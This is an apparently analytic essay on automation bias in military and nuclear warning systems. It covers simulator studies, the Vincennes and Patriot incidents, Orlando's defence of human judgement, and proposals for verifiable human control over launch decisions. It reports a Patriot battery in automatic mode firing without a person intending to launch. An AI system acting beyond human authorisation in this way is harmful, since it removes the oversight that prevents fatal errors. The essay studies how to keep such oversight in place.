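Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, or to miss what the machine has not flagged. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested both mistakes in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which 80 students did a simulated flying task, some with a computer that told them when something needed attention. Students without the computer responded correctly to 97 per cent of a set of events, but students whose computer failed to flag those events responded to only 59 per cent. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65 per cent of the time, even though other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it.

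That 65 per cent figure is in the second row of the table. In the extreme crisis, such a reviewer would raise the chance that an approved alarm was real from 58 per cent to only 68 per cent.

Mosier and colleagues found much the same in a 1998 simulator study of airline pilots, so the result is not limited to students with little at stake in a laboratory. When a false message reported an engine fire, nearly all of the pilots shut down the engine. Many later remembered other signs of fire that had not been there.

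In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn studied who is most prone to the bias, using a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary, and could change their answers after receiving advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident participants were in themselves, and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

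This result is more useful than a simple average because the people in a nuclear crisis would differ in the same way. Officers who worked with a tool every day could learn where it fails. A president might know just enough about AI to be impressed by it, and would hear the tool's conclusions from officers who presented it as highly competent. But the experiment tested members of the public on pictures of aircraft, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a command post.

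Horowitz (2026) expects automation bias to become less likely as militaries gain experience with AI. I am less sure that this applies to attack warning, where officers would gain experience almost entirely from harmless events. After watching the software correctly dismiss several hundred of them, an officer would have good reason to trust it on falling rocket bodies, but might well trust it on an attack too, which that experience would not justify.

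Some evidence comes from war, but it is hard to interpret. Agahi writes that the United States used AI to identify possible targets in Iran in 2026, which made targeting much faster. She cites the 28 February strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as an example of relying on AI assessments without adequately checking the underlying intelligence. But flawed intelligence could have led to the same strike without AI, so the example supports her point only to the extent that AI contributed to the choice of target.

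### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. About seven minutes later the Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

Recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed that it had correctly tracked the airliner climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification signal. But crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that the airliner was descending towards the ship and picking up speed. They had also linked it to a signal used by Iranian F-14 fighters. Rogers decided to fire less than four minutes after first hearing of a possible threat.

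The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the equipment had worked as designed. It suggested that stress had played a major part, as had the crew's fixation on the attack they expected, which led them to distort the data without realising it. The design had made this easier because the large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads. One later explanation is that the system had changed the airliner's track number during the incident, so anyone who looked up the old number saw readings from a different aircraft that really was descending.

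This was nearly the reverse of automation bias, because the crew would probably have held fire if they had read their machine's data more accurately. Rogers had the authority to decide, but the correct information on board did not reach him in the minutes he had. The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, was watching the same aircraft and judged it harmless.

Aegis had recorded the aircraft's height, speed and signal, but it had not concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, so these records do not show that it should have made the decision. A program that did draw conclusions about the aircraft's identity might have reasoned as the crew did, starting from the fact that an unidentified aircraft had left a military airfield during a battle.

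### The Patriot batteries, 2003

Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, a crew believed a machine that was wrong. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot air-defence battery classified a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The Patriot crew had about a minute to respond. They fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

The British inquiry found several causes. The software's criteria for recognising such a missile were so broad that an ordinary aircraft could meet them. The Tornado's equipment for identifying it as friendly had probably failed. The battery also lacked a working link to its headquarters, where officers with a wider view of the air traffic might have recognised the aircraft. The crew made the final decision to fire, but in that minute they had almost no other information to check the machine's identification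 against.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew received an order to bring their launchers to readiness, and the system, which was in automatic mode, then fired by itself. If so, a person took the last step before the launch without intending to fire.

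Between those incidents, an American F-16 pilot made the opposite mistake, firing at a Patriot battery after his instruments warned him that a hostile radar had locked on. He destroyed the battery's radar but hurt nobody.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that the Patriot had operated largely automatically and that its crews had trained to trust the software. That suited the heavy missile attacks engineers had designed the system for. In Iraq, however, friendly aircraft made more than 4,000 flights for every enemy missile the Patriots engaged. If the software mistook one flight in 4,000 for a missile, about half of its missile alarms would be false. Nuclear attack warning has the same problem in a far more extreme form, since every nuclear alarm so far has been false.

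In the Tornado case, crews needed a second source of information or a good reason to expect the software to be wrong. Being faster or better trained would not have solved the problem. The Vincennes crew had a second source but misread it under pressure. A person approved the shots in both cases, so a rule requiring that approval would not have changed either outcome.

### Orlando's defence of human error

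Nathan Orlando, a political scientist at Benedictine College in Kansas, thinks the human tendency to depart from instructions is a safeguard. In an article in the journal *Survival*, as summarised by the Russian-language news outlet RTVI, he draws on Schelling and on Bernard Brodie, an early theorist of nuclear strategy, to argue that deterrence depends on time, communication and the ability to reassess. He thinks that doubt, fear and caution keep deterrence stable, even though they look like weaknesses in a person following a procedure, and that a machine has none of them.

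His best example is Petrov, who trusted his own reasoning over his instruments. Orlando also describes an alarm of 5 October 1960, when a new radar in Greenland reported a Soviet missile attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. Before NORAD had informed the president, staff at the station worked out that the radar signals had bounced off the Moon as it rose over Norway. In a familiar account of that day, a NORAD commander asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and learned that he was in New York, which made an attack on the United States seem unlikely.

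The examples are weaker than Orlando makes them. According to RTVI's summary, he thinks Petrov's superiors would almost certainly have ordered a launch if Petrov had passed on the warning as real. But the warning would still have had to get past other officers. In 1960 the officers who questioned a warning broke no rule, because questioning warnings was their job, as it was in 1979 and 1980. Most of the record therefore supports procedures that leave room for judgement, and only Petrov's case offers much evidence for disobedience.

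People also err towards launching. The crew of the Vincennes had doubts and fears too, and fear helped them see an attack that was not there. Most volunteers in the virtual-reality experiment chose nuclear retaliation when they could have waited. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that researchers and policymakers are fixated on AI launching nuclear weapons and neglect more realistic threats. It would be hard to show that human departures from procedure have done more good than harm, because writers remember the officer who averted a disaster and seldom count the small misjudgements that made an ordinary alarm worse.

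A narrower version of Orlando's argument can still hold despite this objection. A procedure could let officers' doubt stop a launch without letting their confidence start one, which would be dangerous. Suppose any one of three officers could stop a launch by rejecting the warning, and each rejected 35 per cent of false alarms, as the students did. If they judged independently, together they would reject 73 per cent. They would also reject more real warnings. If each wrongly rejected 5 per cent of those, together they would reject 14 per cent. A country could accept that risk if its submarines could retaliate later. If all three officers relied on the same computer's summary, however, they would tend to make the same mistakes, and the gain would be much smaller.

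Orlando thinks AI could help with intelligence and data analysis but should never take the launch decision. He weakens his case somewhat by conceding that uncertainty about automated launch would strengthen deterrence. Since nobody can be sure that rivals will obey a ban, he expects attackers to fear a response free of human conscience or hesitation. This is a version of the "madman theory", which holds that leaders are more frightening if they seem irrational enough to carry out a terrible threat. If he is right, a government benefits from keeping its rivals unsure whether a person is in control, and so has a reason not to let anyone check.

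### Making control checkable

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments need agreements that turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. The incidents above suggest what some of those safeguards would have to do.

The simplest measure is to keep independent sensor channels. Satellite and radar data would reach the duty officers directly as well as through the software that combines them, as some of the data did in November 1979. An inspector could check this by switching off the software during an exercise and seeing whether the officers could still make an assessment. Independent channels would require extra equipment and give the officers a few more displays to watch. They would not help if only one kind of sensor could detect an attack in time, as might happen with gliders.

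Under testing rules, examiners would assess the officers and the software together. They would show officers simulated warnings, some of them false, with the AI's verdict attached, and record how many false ones the officers approved. If officers rejected 29 false warnings in a row, examiners could be 95 per cent confident that they approved fewer than 10 per cent of such warnings. Showing that the rate was below 1 per cent would take 299 rejections in a row. At one false warning a week, the first test would take about seven months and the second nearly six years. The tests would also have to include realistic attacks, or an officer could pass by rejecting everything.

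Such tests work best when people do not know they are being tested. Airports test screeners this way by adding false images of weapons to their X-ray pictures. Fooling a screener delays a passenger, but when a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live screens in 1979, fighters took off. So nuclear examiners would have to use a separate copy of the system and accept that officers might be more careful there than on a dull night shift.

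A minimum deliberation period is harder to design. Suppose the United States forbade any launch order until five minutes after the radars reported. In an ordinary attack from Russia, the radars would report at minute 15, so the president could give the order at minute 20 with 2.5 minutes to spare. In a 15-minute submarine attack on the silos, the rule would make launching before impact impossible. The same would be true of gliders that the radars detected only three minutes away. A fixed period would therefore mean giving up launch on warning for every attack with a short flight time. A government that wanted the rule would have to accept the loss of some silo missiles. It could exempt a delayed order like Winnefeld's, because the president can cancel it.

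An enemy who knew about the delay rule might plan an attack to finish before the delay ended, although the submarines could still retaliate. The more practical difficulty is that a president with sole authority could set the rule aside at the worst moment. Engineers could build the delay into the equipment, for example by releasing the launch codes only after a set time, but that would bring back the always/never problem because it would also delay a sound order.

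These checks work mainly inside one country. Congress's auditors could inspect test results and ask to see the software switched off. A foreign government could not, because the details that would prove the promise would also reveal how to deceive the warning system. Even if it were allowed to inspect, engineers could change the software the next day. States could still publish their procedures, as resolution 80/23 urges, or describe their testing to one another, but the recipients would have to take most of it on trust.

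Physical measures are easier to verify than a state of mind, because inspectors can see whether a missile has a warhead on it or whether a crew would need hours to prepare it, while a rival cannot see whether an officer has read the radar data. If nobody can launch a missile within minutes, officers also have time to check a warning, even if they are inclined to trust the computer. Indian Defense News notes that India has proposed a UN resolution every year since 1998 calling for weapons to be taken off alert.

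Drawing on the study of deterrence, Horowitz similarly argues that nuclear-armed states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways when they are confident their forces could survive a first strike and retaliate. If so, a promise of human control is more credible from a country with submarines safely at sea than from one that expects to lose its leader and its weapons in the first five minutes of an attack.
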